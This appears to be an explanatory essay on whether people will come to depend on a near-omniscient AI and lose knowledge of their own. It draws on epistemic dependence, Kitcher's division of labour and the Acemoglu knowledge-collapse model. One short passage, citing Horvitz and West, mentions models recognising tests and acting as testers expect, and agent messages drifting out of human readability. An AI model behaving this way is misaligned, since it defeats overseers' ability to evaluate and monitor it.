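# Will people come to depend on an all-knowing AI while knowing little themselves?

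## What the forecast claims, and the ideas it rests on

One forecast is that AI systems will come to answer nearly every question better than any person can, that people will accept the answers because they are usually right, and that over a generation or two people will lose the knowledge they would need to find, check or even follow those answers. "All-knowing AI" here means such a system, which need not be literally omniscient. Some people disagree and expect people and AI to go on sharing the work because each has something the other lacks. Others think this sharing is only a passing stage, and still others think it is sensible to defer to a better-informed system, as it already is with a good doctor.

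A hospital doctor in 2045 might see a patient with a failing liver and confusing test results. The hospital's AI reads the scans, the blood work and the patient's genome, and recommends a combination of three drugs that no textbook lists. The doctor prescribes them and the patient recovers. When the patient's daughter asks why the drugs worked, the doctor can read out the explanation on the screen but cannot tell whether it is a good one. If the system went down, neither the doctor nor her colleagues would know how to begin treating such a patient.

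Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that once AI surpasses doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have at least a provisional obligation to align their verdicts with the AI's, even though they cannot follow how it reached them. Yet Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The epistemic cost of opacity*, argue that a doctor in roughly this position does not know that the AI's verdict is right, because as far as she can tell it could easily have been wrong, and a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. If both arguments hold, doctors will be obliged to act on verdicts they do not know to be right.

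Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, extend the case to all of science. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly, for instance with a vaccine or a proof, but gives no reasons. They think people should use its answers, but that a world which relied on it would have lost something, since nobody could explain why the vaccine works or carry on if the oracle went away.

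### Believing on other people's evidence

The doctor's position is an example of epistemic dependence, which means relying on another person or system for beliefs one could not justify alone. Everyone does this every day. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began by listing things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine tracking down the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

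Suppose A has done the research and has good evidence for a claim. B has none of that evidence, but has good reason to think A has done the research. Hardwig argues that B then has good reason to believe the claim. This is an odd sort of reason, because it doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself. Hardwig calls B's belief rational even if B can't do the research, judge it, or understand it. Anyone who denies this, he argues, has to accept that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members become, since each of them holds a smaller share of the evidence.

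He then concludes that being rational sometimes means deferring to experts, a conclusion many readers dislike. His reason is that a layperson who insists on thinking for himself about a specialist matter will mostly end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. The layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment if he can.

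Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of a rare kind of particle event. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The 99 authors then split into five groups to analyse it, and one group of 40 spent some 60 person-years on about a third of the material. Many of them could not have explained how a given number in the paper was obtained. All 99 were experimentalists who could not have made the changes to theory that their result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows the result and no single member does.

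B may rely on C, who relies on A, but Hardwig insists that the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. This requirement matters a great deal for AI.

### Having the answer and understanding it

Even where dependence gives people true beliefs, it may not give them understanding, which is a grasp of why something is so, good enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out the contrast. A traveller can know from being told that the next train comes at 4:15, while knowing very little else about trains. Understanding involves seeing how things are connected, so a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how a change in one part will affect another. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides has a true belief about the cause,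 but will probably still want to ask how the moon does it.

The mathematician Terence Tao makes a similar point. In a February 2026 *Atlantic* interview, quoted by the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), he compares using AI tools on mathematical problems to taking a helicopter to a destination. The traveller gets there but misses the rest of what made the trip worthwhile.

It is unclear whether an AI can pass on understanding simply by explaining itself, since philosophers disagree about whether even a human teacher can. Malfatti reports as the standard view that telling people things transmits knowledge, but that understanding is very hard or impossible to transmit, and a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which a student comes to understand. Other philosophers point to easy cases, such as when someone late for a meeting says "traffic" and the listener understands at once.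 Whether an explanation works seems to depend on how much the listener already knows. The daughter in the hospital could follow "traffic" but not a dense account of liver enzymes, and by 2045 perhaps the doctor could not follow that account either. So the forecast could come true even if the AI explains its reasons, as long as people have stopped learning the background they would need to understand them.

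People can't always tell that this has happened to them. The encyclopedia cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil on illusions of understanding, which shows that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but turn out to be quite wrong.

### Spreading the work over many minds

The division of cognitive labour, in its broad sense, is any arrangement in which different people, or people and machines, do different parts of the work of finding things out and making decisions. Kitcher (1990) used the phrase more narrowly in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, where he asked how a scientific community should distribute its members among rival theories and methods. He showed that the best distribution for the community can differ from the one that results when each member makes the best choice for themselves.

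He imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays give any single chemist the better chance. Each chemist is rational, so they all use X-rays. If guesswork was the only method that would have worked, they never find the structure.

Kitcher puts this into a simple formula. Suppose a method with *n* people on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its highest possible chance of success and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches *p* as people join. If at most one of two methods can work and there are *N* chemists in all, the community does best by putting (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k* of them on method 1, the better one. With 100 chemists, *k* = 0.1, and maximum chances of 60% and 30%, the best split is 53 to 47. It gives about an 89%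 chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone works on the better method. Chemists who only want the prize for being first will drift towards the less crowded method without any planning, and in this example they settle near 67 to 33, which does almost as well.

Kitcher admits that the model is highly idealised, but its lesson is still relevant to a world with one trusted adviser. A community can gain from having some members work on a method that everyone, themselves included, considers less promising. If all the chemists ask the same AI which method to use and follow its advice, all 100 will again work on X-rays, unless the AI recommends different methods to different chemists.

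### When the expert is a machine

Hardwig's argument about laypeople who cannot check experts also seems to apply to the doctor of 2045, who cannot check the AI. In one respect, the AI's reliability is easier to judge, because testers can run it on thousands of problems with known answers, while most patients have to go by a doctor's reputation.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, denies that the argument carries over to AI. She distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. Scientists trust colleagues who can answer for their work, and they police one another through training, peer review and records that others can check. They also rely on instruments, but the accepted view, as she reads it, allows this only where a trustworthy person understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it.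 Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that users cannot follow how they reach a result, even a reliable one. If nobody can follow a system, Hardwig's chain does not end with a person who understands it and can answer for it.

Ortmann's *Of opaque oracles* disagrees, citing AlphaFold2, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. It argues that scientists may depend on an opaque system once they have established that it is reliable, and that this raises no new problem for the theory of knowledge. Medicine offers some support, since doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. Opacity is also not unique to machines, since researchers' own thinking is not fully transparent to them, as Koskinen grants.

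Opacity therefore looks like a weak objection to using any single answer. Heidari and Mohseni make a better objection, about what happens to a whole field. They concede that reliability may be enough for knowledge but deny that it is enough for understanding. Few researchers can compute by hand what their statistical software computes, but when they gave up the task, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers, whom a puzzled user could ask. AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. Unlike the 99 physicists, who understood their result between them, the doctor and her colleagues share only access to the system.

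AI also makes second opinions less useful. Hardwig's layperson can at least have one expert vouch for another. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that AI can combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, so users have fewer occasions to compare sources. Consulting a different company's model may help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across companies. The study compared the models with chance, not with people, who also fall for the same tempting wrong answers.

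Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. As a rough comparison, earlier research puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging *n* sources whose errors are equally large and correlate at *r* is only as accurate as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisers, compared with about 2.1 for three people at 0.2. The 0.77 probably overstates the models' shared blind spots, because errors also correlate when events are hard to predict. Two sensible forecasters who both give 60% to something that then fails to happen are off by the same amount.

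Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared. He detected no such effect, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters who have little reason to copy weaker forecasters.

### Two questions and four outcomes

Arguments about the forecast often treat the question of whether people still add anything to the result as the same as whether they still know much. People add something when a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Knowledge here means unaided knowledge, which is what people can recall, explain or do without the AI. The two questions can have different answers, so there are four possible outcomes.

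| | People know much unaided | People know little unaided |
|---|---|---|
| **People improve on the AI's answers** | Informed partners | Partners whose own knowledge has thinned |
| **People do not improve on them** | Informed dependents | Ignorant dependents |

A doctor who sometimes overrules the AI, and is right to, is an informed partner. People whose knowledge has thinned can also be partners, because they can contribute without expertise. In *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, a note on learning in a world of powerful AI, Matuschak mentions signals that the system cannot perceive, such as someone's gut reaction to a proposal. The doctor of 2045 is an ignorant dependent. Dependents can also be informed, and the standard example is today's chess players, who know a great deal about the game but have little to teach the best programs.

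The four positions fit this grid fairly well. Those who expect people to stop learning predict ignorant dependents. Those who expect a lasting division of labour predict informed partners; Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) grants that AI threatens a lot of white-collar work but still predicts that expertise will gain in value. Those who think the partnership will not last are committed only to the bottom row, though chess suggests that they may picture its left-hand side. Those who favour deferring to a system that knows more make a claim about what people ought to do. They too place people in the bottom row wherever the AI is better, and they are no more troubled by ignorance there than by a patient's ignorance of pharmacology.

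Nobody seems to forecast that people will know less and yet remain AI's partners for long, and there is a reason to doubt that they could. Much of what people add today comes from catching errors, which takes knowledge, so people who lose the knowledge should soon be unable to contribute in this way. Matuschak gives the example of supervising an AI that translates code between two programming languages. The supervisor has to know both languages, but only as long as the AI makes mistakes. Matuschak thinks other knowledge will stay useful, especially the kind needed to guide work on loosely defined problems such as urban planning, where people often find out what they want only by doing the task.

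The lower left corner has the opposite weakness. Once people add nothing, they lose one of the main reasons for learning, and are left with learning for pleasure, for status, or because an institution demands it. Heidari and Mohseni want institutions to demand it. They assume for the sake of argument that AI does the main work of research faster than people do, with fewer mistakes and less bias. Even then, they want scientists to remain able to explain and contest the results, and people to keep choosing the questions. In the grid's terms, they argue that informed dependence is worthwhile, though they concede that its drawbacks include delaying some discoveries.

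## The case that people will stop learning and depend on AI

People could come to know little and depend on AI without being lazy. Studying takes time, and most adults study a subject to make better decisions, such as what to prescribe, where to put their savings, or how to fix a program. If an AI gives them decisions about as good as those they would reach by studying, it is sensible to study less. The best argument for the forecast is that even if each person who studies less is choosing well for themselves, everyone can end up worse off, because study also produces knowledge that other people rely on.

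### How much a student would bother to learn

*Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (Gao, 2025) models a student who decides how much to learn. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and a student with ability *a* can solve every problem up to difficulty *a*. The AI can attempt every problem up to difficulty *d* and solves each with probability *p*. Learning takes more effort for some students than others, and each student weighs that effort against the number of problems they can solve with the AI's help.

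A student who stops below the AI's level uses it as a "solver". Learning more then helps only when the AI gets a problem wrong, so if the AI is right with probability *p*, an extra unit of learning is worth 1 − *p*. A student who goes past the AI's level uses it as a "helper", to learn with less effort. An extra unit is then worth 1, because the AI can't do the problems at that level. An AI that is right 90% of the time therefore cuts the reward for learning by 90% for students who stay below its level, but doesn't reduce it for students who go past it.

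As a result, nobody ends up at about the AI's level, because a student there would always do better to learn either less or more. To illustrate how big the gap can be with made-up numbers, suppose that reaching ability *a* takes *a*²/2*t* units of effort, where *t* is the student's talent, from 0 to 1. Without AI, each student would learn up to *a* = *t*. With an AI that can attempt the easier half of all problems and gets half of those right, students with talent below 0.67 learn half as much as before, and no student ends up with an ability between 0.33 and 0.67. If the AI gets 90% right, the cut-off rises to 0.91, and everyone below it learns a tenth as much as before. Once an AI that accurate can attempt more than 55% of the problems, even the most talented student stops trying to get ahead of it.

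AI can also make learning easier, for instance by explaining things patiently at any hour, which encourages people to learn more. But for students below the AI's level, a more accurate AI leads to more learning only if it reduces the effort of each extra unit of learning by more than it reduces the reward.

Gao argues for assignments without AI only when students overrate the AI's accuracy, which leads them to learn too little even for their own purposes. If the AI is right 60% of the time and students think it is right 80% of the time, teachers can correct the mistake by giving a quarter of the marks for work done without AI. If students judge the accuracy correctly, there is no reason to keep AI out of any assignment, because students who learn less are then making the right choice and, in this model, harm nobody else. Gao does note at the end that AI progress may stall if too few people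 know more than the AI does.

### Study that also helps other people

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start with the harm to everyone else. They argue that a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how diseases work or what a bond is, and knowledge of the specific case, such as this patient's symptoms or this saver's plans and appetite for risk. Each kind makes the other more valuable. A doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat the patient if she doesn't understand the disease.

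People usually gain general knowledge while solving their own problems. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug to fix her own system also learns something about that sort of bug. If she writes it up on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, it will help many others but do little for her. Since one person's contribution to the shared stock of knowledge is tiny, nobody in the model studies in order to add to it. The stock grows as a by-product of people solving their own problems.

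In the basic version of the model, AI advice replaces only specific knowledge, such as which drugs suit a doctor's patient or which funds a saver should buy. People then have much less reason to study, so the by-product of studying shrinks too.

In plain notation, let *h* be how much each person studies, *A* the accuracy of the AI's advice, *X* how accurately society knows the general facts, and *Y* how accurately a person knows their own case. (Accuracy here means precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error.) Then:

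*Y* = *Y*₀ + *bh* + *A*

People know about their own case what they would know anyway (*Y*₀), plus what their study reveals, plus what the AI tells them. Their payoff is:

payoff = *P*(*X*) × [*v* + *w* × *P*(*Y*)] − *h*^α/α

*P* converts accuracy into the chance of being close enough to the truth, so it rises towards 1 with diminishing returns. General knowledge is worth *v* by itself, and *w* more if the person also gets their own case right. Because *P*(*X*) multiplies the whole bracket, knowing the case is worth nothing to someone without general knowledge. The last term is the cost of study, and since α is greater than 1, each extra hour costs more than the one before. People study until another hour isn't worth it, which happens when:

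*w* × *b* × *P*(*X*) × *P*′(*Y*) = *h*^(α − 1)

Here *P*′(*Y*) is the gain from knowing one's own case slightly better. A larger shared stock raises the left-hand side, and people study more. A more accurate AI raises *Y*, which lowers *P*′(*Y*), and people study less. The final equation takes the stock from this period (*X*₁) to the next (*X*₂):

1/*X*₂ = 1/(*X*₁ + *cNh*) + *D*

Each of the *N* people who share what they learn adds *ch* to the stock. *D* is how fast the world changes, since new diseases and financial products make old knowledge less useful. The problem arises because no one's payoff includes the total contribution, *cNh*.

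### How the stock runs down

Suppose, in a made-up example simpler than these equations, that a society's stock of medical knowledge loses 10% of its value every year and doctors' study adds 10 units a year. The stock settles at 100, where the yearly loss is also 10. If doctors then study half as much and add only 5 units a year, the stock falls by half and settles at 50.

The stock of knowledge may keep falling if a smaller stock also makes study less worthwhile. Suppose doctors add 12.5*S*²/(2,500 + *S*²) units a year when the stock is *S*. That is still 10 units at a stock of 100, but it drops quickly as the stock gets small. If AI halves the amount of study at every level of the stock, doctors always add less than the stock loses. The stock falls from 100 to 64 after ten years and 43 after twenty, and keeps falling towards zero.

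Smaller cuts in study do less damage, up to a point:

| Cut in study | Where a stock of 100 settles | Level below which the stock runs down to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 |
| 10% | 82 | 30 |
| 19% | 59 | 43 |
| 21% | 0 | Any level |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a condition about how people respond to incentives, their model has an accuracy threshold for AI. Below the threshold, a society's stock of knowledge can settle at a high level or at zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. As AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet at the threshold. Above the threshold, the stock goes to zero from any starting point, which they call knowledge collapse. A small improvement in AI near the threshold can therefore cause a very large drop in what a society eventually knows.

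The condition is that study responds strongly to its rewards. The elasticity of study, 1/(α − 1) in the equations, has to be above 4. At 4, a 10% fall in the reward for studying cuts study by about a third. The threshold comes from what happens when the stock *X* is nearly gone. Keeping a very small stock from shrinking takes an amount of study proportional to *X*², while people supply an amount proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so as the stock shrinks, study falls faster than the amount needed to maintain it, and the stock never recovers.

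If the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap, and any stock of general knowledge above zero settles at the same positive level. But that level falls as AI advice becomes more accurate, and it approaches zero as accuracy grows without limit. If AI knew everything about individual cases, the elasticity would affect only whether general knowledge fell to zero suddenly or gradually.

An elasticity above 4 seems high for doctors, who have to qualify before they can practise, but more plausible for people who answer strangers' questions online for free. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate the elasticity. The MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), cites falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as suggestive evidence that generative AI has already hurt the creation of shared knowledge.

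### Why better advice can leave people worse off

In the model, people study less only because the AI's advice is good enough to make up for it, so their own decision doesn't harm them. They are harmed because earlier generations' choices to study less have already shrunk the stock of knowledge.

More accurate AI advice helps people directly, but each improvement helps less because there is less error left to correct. It also harms them indirectly by reducing general knowledge, and each further loss hurts more when little remains. Under a mild assumption about how much people initially know about their own case, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a peak and then falls. The peak can be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice does harm in the long run.

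With a high elasticity, people near the collapse threshold know less even about their own cases as the AI improves, because they lose more by studying less than they gain from better advice. After the collapse, the advice is just as accurate, but it is useless because people no longer have the general knowledge to act on it.

This last step depends heavily on *P*(*X*) multiplying everything. Yet the doctor of 2045 prescribes the three drugs without understanding them, and her patient recovers. The AI's advice is worthless without general knowledge only if the AI supplies facts about the patient and the doctor has to supply the medical knowledge, which is odd for a system meant to know nearly everything. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption as an approximation to a world in which people already share general knowledge well and AI does not invent new treatments.

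### Making AI less accurate, or sharing knowledge better

Since accuracy causes the problem in the model, one remedy is to limit the AI's accuracy. A regulator would add enough random noise to the AI's recommendations to bring them to the level of accuracy that is best in the long run. If the stock has already fallen too far, a temporary moratorium on AI advice would come first, and people would have to study again. The MIT Stone Center describes this two-phase policy as necessary in general, but according to the paper, the moratorium is unnecessary if the stock is high enough at the start.

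A moratorium also has to start early enough. In the example above, where AI halves study, withdrawing the AI after 20 years would let the stock recover from 43 to 100, though it would reach only 55 after ten years. After 33 years the stock is below 25, and from there it falls to zero even without AI. The paper's proof likewise assumes that the stock is still high enough to recover when the AI is withdrawn.

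The policy would be harder to justify and carry out than it looks on paper. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, so a moratorium of any finite length doesn't lower their measure, however many patients get worse treatment while it lasts. After the moratorium, a regulator would have to put errors into medical advice on purpose and defend this to the people who receive it. The regulator would also have to set the accuracy precisely. When a very large community shares its knowledge, the best accuracy is 1/α of the accuracy that causes collapse. Collapse is a trap only if α is below 1.25, and in that case the best accuracy is less than 20% below the level that causes collapse.

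Sharing knowledge better is a more attractive remedy, because in the model it always raises welfare. When more people can use what each person learns, for instance through open repositories, professional networks or public forums, the shared stock of knowledge grows and studying becomes more worthwhile for everyone. But in large communities, the AI accuracy that a society can tolerate rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share. Going from a thousand people to a million would roughly double it, and doubling it again would take a trillion people.

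*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them, which shapes the beliefs it learns from next. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably helps people get closer to the truth. Specialised AIs that learn from local or topic-specific data do help, and replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one question. So a single all-knowing adviser would be a poor way to pool knowledge, even though it would reach the most people.

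### Who would go on learning anyway

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no old people. Each generation consists of identical people who study once, for their own benefit, and then make way for the next. She draws on work by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that in every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. Grandmothers put their effort into dependents, and experienced professionals often put theirs into apprentices or their own reputations. These people aren't working for the reward of solving their own problems, which is the reward AI advice takes away.

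She is right that this changes the mathematics, because the stock can no longer settle at zero if some people add to it every year regardless of the private return. How much they help depends on how many there are. In the example where AI halves study, a group that adds one unit a year, a tenth of what all doctors added before AI, keeps the stock at about 15, while a group that adds two units keeps it at about 53.

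Robbins's argument is weaker on where the next grandmothers will come from. An expert of 65 may teach out of love for the subject, but she probably learned it at 25 to get her own work done. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight", because today's clinicians trained before AI was everywhere, while later ones may have to supervise AI without having built the skills. Robbins's floor could therefore last thirty years and then disappear. She proposes paid posts in medicine, law, engineering and education for senior practitioners who would check and correct what AI produces. This would help only if these professions also kept training juniors to fill the posts.

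Curiosity has an advantage here because it gives beginners a reason to learn at any age. But it is unevenly spread, since many people would study astronomy for fun and fewer would study liver pharmacology or sewage treatment. Acemoglu and colleagues don't include curiosity, but one of their extensions is relevant to people who contribute generously. It lets contributions to the shared stock of knowledge fall more slowly than study does. If halving study cuts the contribution by only about 30%, the elasticity has to exceed 8 before collapse becomes a trap.

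Acemoglu and colleagues discuss compulsory training only briefly. They say that rules such as a minimum number of years of medical training make study less elastic, which puts medicine in the safer case, where AI erodes general knowledge without creating a trap. Robbins objects that this treats training as a detail of the cost of effort. The paper probably also understates what training can do. If the law made every doctor learn a fixed amount, that learning would add to the stock of general knowledge every year, whatever the elasticity, and the stock could never reach zero. But the law can more easily make a trainee spend six years in medical school than make her work through cases that an AI would solve for her. Whether training still works therefore depends on how much people learn with AI at hand, which experiments would have to measure.

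The hardest assumption to defend is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, and Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in two ways. In one extension, better AI also helps people to pool what they know. General knowledge still vanishes as advice improves, unless the pooling grows extremely fast. With an elasticity of 5, each extra unit of accuracy would have to multiply the number of people who effectively share by about twelve. In the other extension, AI makes discoveries of its own, and the last equation becomes:

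1/*X*₂ = 1/(*X*₁ + *cNh* + *s*) + *D*

where *s* is what the AI adds. They think *s* is most likely to be large where a computer can check the results, as in games or formal proofs, and small where nothing can tell the AI that it is wrong. With any positive *s*, the stock never falls to zero. It does still shrink as the AI's advice gets better.

But that comparison holds *s* fixed while *A* rises, and an all-knowing AI would raise both. In these equations, if *A* grows without limit, people stop studying, however large the stock is. If *s* is very large, the stock stays near its ceiling of 1/*D*, however little people study. If both happen, people learn nothing and still make excellent decisions. The equations then support the forecast that people will stop learning, but not the warning that they will be worse off for it.

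The equations may make this society look better off than it would be, because they assume each generation can use the shared stock of general knowledge without studying it. In practice, people have to study it first. People who had stopped studying would, like the doctor of 2045, need the AI to apply it for them.

### Understanding AI less while it understands people better

Even people who want to learn may find that AI itself gets harder to understand. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned of this in *Science* in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to keep enough insight to oversee AI systems, though not to understand every parameter, and they argue that even partial understanding helps to catch risks early.

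One obstacle is what Horvitz and West call operational opacity. AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, in repeated cycles that can go faster than people can understand. People can see the results improve while they become less able to explain how. Horvitz and West want the systems that help build AI to produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine. But if the argument about incentives is right, fewer people will have the background to follow them.

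Horvitz and West use the term interactional opacity for a problem that arises when AI agents mostly communicate with one another. The agents' messages may drift away from human language and patterns of reasoning, so that their behaviour stays coherent within the group but makes little sense to outsiders. Horvitz and West recommend that researchers study such groups closely and encourage forms of communication that people can still read.

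Meanwhile AI learns more about people. Agents that work with someone for a long time can build detailed models of the person's preferences, motives and fears. Horvitz and West worry about the asymmetry. The knowledge-collapse model adds another concern, because an agent that knows its user this well can give very accurate advice about the user's own case (*A* in the equations), and a higher *A* means less study. Models may also learn to recognise when someone is testing them and respond as the testers expect, which would make even careful study of AI less informative. Horvitz and West therefore want tests that look more like real use.

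They also fear that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". This could happen for the same reason the programmer doesn't write up her bug. When someone learns how a system works and catches a fault in it, most of the benefit goes to other users. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human-centred AI requires a minimum level of human understanding. If few users have a reason of their own to reach that minimum, companies or governments will probably have to pay people to do so.

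## The case that people and AI will keep dividing the work

If people keep improving on what AI can do alone, employers and customers will pay them to keep learning, so governments won't have to. This is the hope behind the forecast that people and AI will keep dividing the work. Its supporters give several reasons, but any that depend on AI being bad at something will no longer hold once AI is good at it. People can also keep a share of the work without needing to know much, like someone who holds the ladder for an electrician.

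### Work that is hard to mark

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer program either passes its tests or fails them, so a developer can let an AI attempt thousands of programming problems and reinforce whatever worked. Nobody can grade a plan for a new bus network that way. It might take ten years to find out how well the plan worked, and passengers, drivers and taxpayers might still disagree.

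While the gap lasts, people have a share of the work that rewards knowledge, since whoever judges the bus plan has to know a good deal about buses and the city. But AI can improve at both kinds of work even as the gap between them widens, so the gap alone doesn't show that people will stay ahead on open-ended work. Human planners also learn from slow and disputed feedback, and an AI can read about far more bus networks than any planner can.

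The economist Tyler Cowen thinks AI will need people for a different reason. He argues that extra intelligence doesn't help much where evidence is scarce. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a podcast interview from 2026, he suggests that physicists may be unable to unite quantum mechanics with general relativity because they lack experimental data, however clever they or their machines are. He also expects AI to produce more ideas in biology than anyone can test by simulation, so "literally millions of humans" will have to run experiments.

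Most of them wouldn't have PhDs, he adds, and would learn only how to test the AI's ideas. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, also counts the people being experimented on ("humans as guinea pigs"). This comes close to forecasting the top right corner of the grid, where people remain AI's partners while knowing less themselves. Until robots can do the work, experiments will need people to carry them out, even if they don't know what the experiments are for. That makes this position more stable than it looked when people mainly contributed by catching errors.

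### Judging answers that nobody can follow

The philosopher Eric Schliesser is more hopeful about experts. Writing on Crooked Timber, he starts from Paul Humphreys's account, in which opacity depends on whether the person who has to decide can survey the steps in time. An AI's answer can therefore be opaque even if someone might reconstruct the steps with enough effort, because there may not be time before the decision or the work may not be worth the expense.

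Schliesser argues that an answer without its steps is fragile. AI systems still make things up, and, as Tao complains, they are bad at reporting how confident they are. Even a system that reported its confidence perfectly would sometimes be wrong, so at the frontier of research, someone very skilled has to check the answer. Schliesser expects checking to become harder and more expensive, because AI will solve the easy problems first and people will understand less of the surrounding field.

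Schliesser argues that machines built to check the AI would need diagnostic tools, maintenance and repair, and would be opaque too, so they would also need checking. He finds a precedent in government. In 1755 Rousseau noted that a ruler can't observe a whole people the way a manager can observe an estate, and has to rely on officials. But officials are also hard to observe, and states have been adding ways to monitor them, and to count and record everyone else, ever since. If AI follows the same pattern, it will create a lot of work for people who can vouch for results.

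The problem doesn't always come back, though, because a checker can be much simpler than the thing it checks. For example, a short program that specialists understand well can check every step of a formal proof, whichever AI wrote it. Medical advice has no equivalent check, so Schliesser's argument is stronger there.

Human checkers also have to be good enough to help. Suppose an expert corrects half of an AI's errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. If the AI gets 90% of cases right, the expert fixes five answers in every 100 cases and spoils about two. If the AI gets 99% right, the same expert fixes one answer in every 200 cases and spoils about four. The expert starts to do more harm than good once the AI's accuracy passes about 96%. Asking the AI to recheck an answer would do less damage than overruling it, but the expert would still have to keep improving as the AI improves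 to stay useful.

Schliesser's prediction is about the value of expertise, which can rise while the number of experts falls. He thinks checking gets expensive partly because fewer people understand the subject. That fits Gao's model, in which only a talented few surpass the AI's level. Schliesser also leaves open whether experts can capture the value they create. If they can't, that value gives people no reason to train.

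### Tools that extend expertise

How much experts gain depends partly on what companies build. The economist David Autor has argued that each new technology changes which expertise is worth having. Autor (2024) points out that farriers, who shoe horses, and typesetters once earned good money for skills that are now obsolete or automated, while oncology and software engineering didn't exist until inventions created a need for them. Expertise also pays because it is scarce. Crossing guards couldn't fill in for air traffic controllers, although most controllers could do a crossing guard's job.

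Autor and his co-authors have since argued for what they call pro-worker AI. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro-worker?* (2026), they argue that some tools make expertise more valuable by helping experts do their jobs better and by extending their expertise to places it couldn't otherwise reach. Their examples include tools for teachers, patent examiners and electricians' assistants.

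Suppose an electrician's assistant points a phone at a fuse box, and the AI suggests a likely fault and the meter reading that would confirm it. The assistant can take on harder jobs and also learns something about faults. If the AI only named the part to replace, the assistant might finish just as many jobs but learn very little.

Autor and his co-authors worry that incentives and business habits favour AI that replaces workers, and they want governments to nudge companies towards tools that help workers instead. Their argument is about what people could choose, and it works only while experts have skills that a tool can extend. For example, an AI that searches for earlier inventions makes a patent examiner more valuable if the examiner is better than the AI at judging whether a new invention really differs from them.

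### What people know that AI does not

An AI could reason better than every patent examiner and still not know what the inventor told a colleague over lunch. Cowen thinks people will keep this sort of knowledge. He concedes the rest to AI, saying at Google DeepMind that AIs are already "just better at knowing things", that the world will have many fewer intellectuals like him, and that probably no priest knows the Bible as well as the strongest models do.

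But he thinks secrets will gain value. In an interview quoted in Engineering Agency's *IRL information asymmetry*, he uses the word "secret" as the investor Peter Thiel does, for knowledge that one person has and others lack. Public information stops being an advantage when anyone can get it from an AI, which leaves private information and the social networks through which people trade it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *What's left for humans?*, gives the examples of matchmaking and expensive houses, where sellers often don't advertise and a broker has to know the right people.

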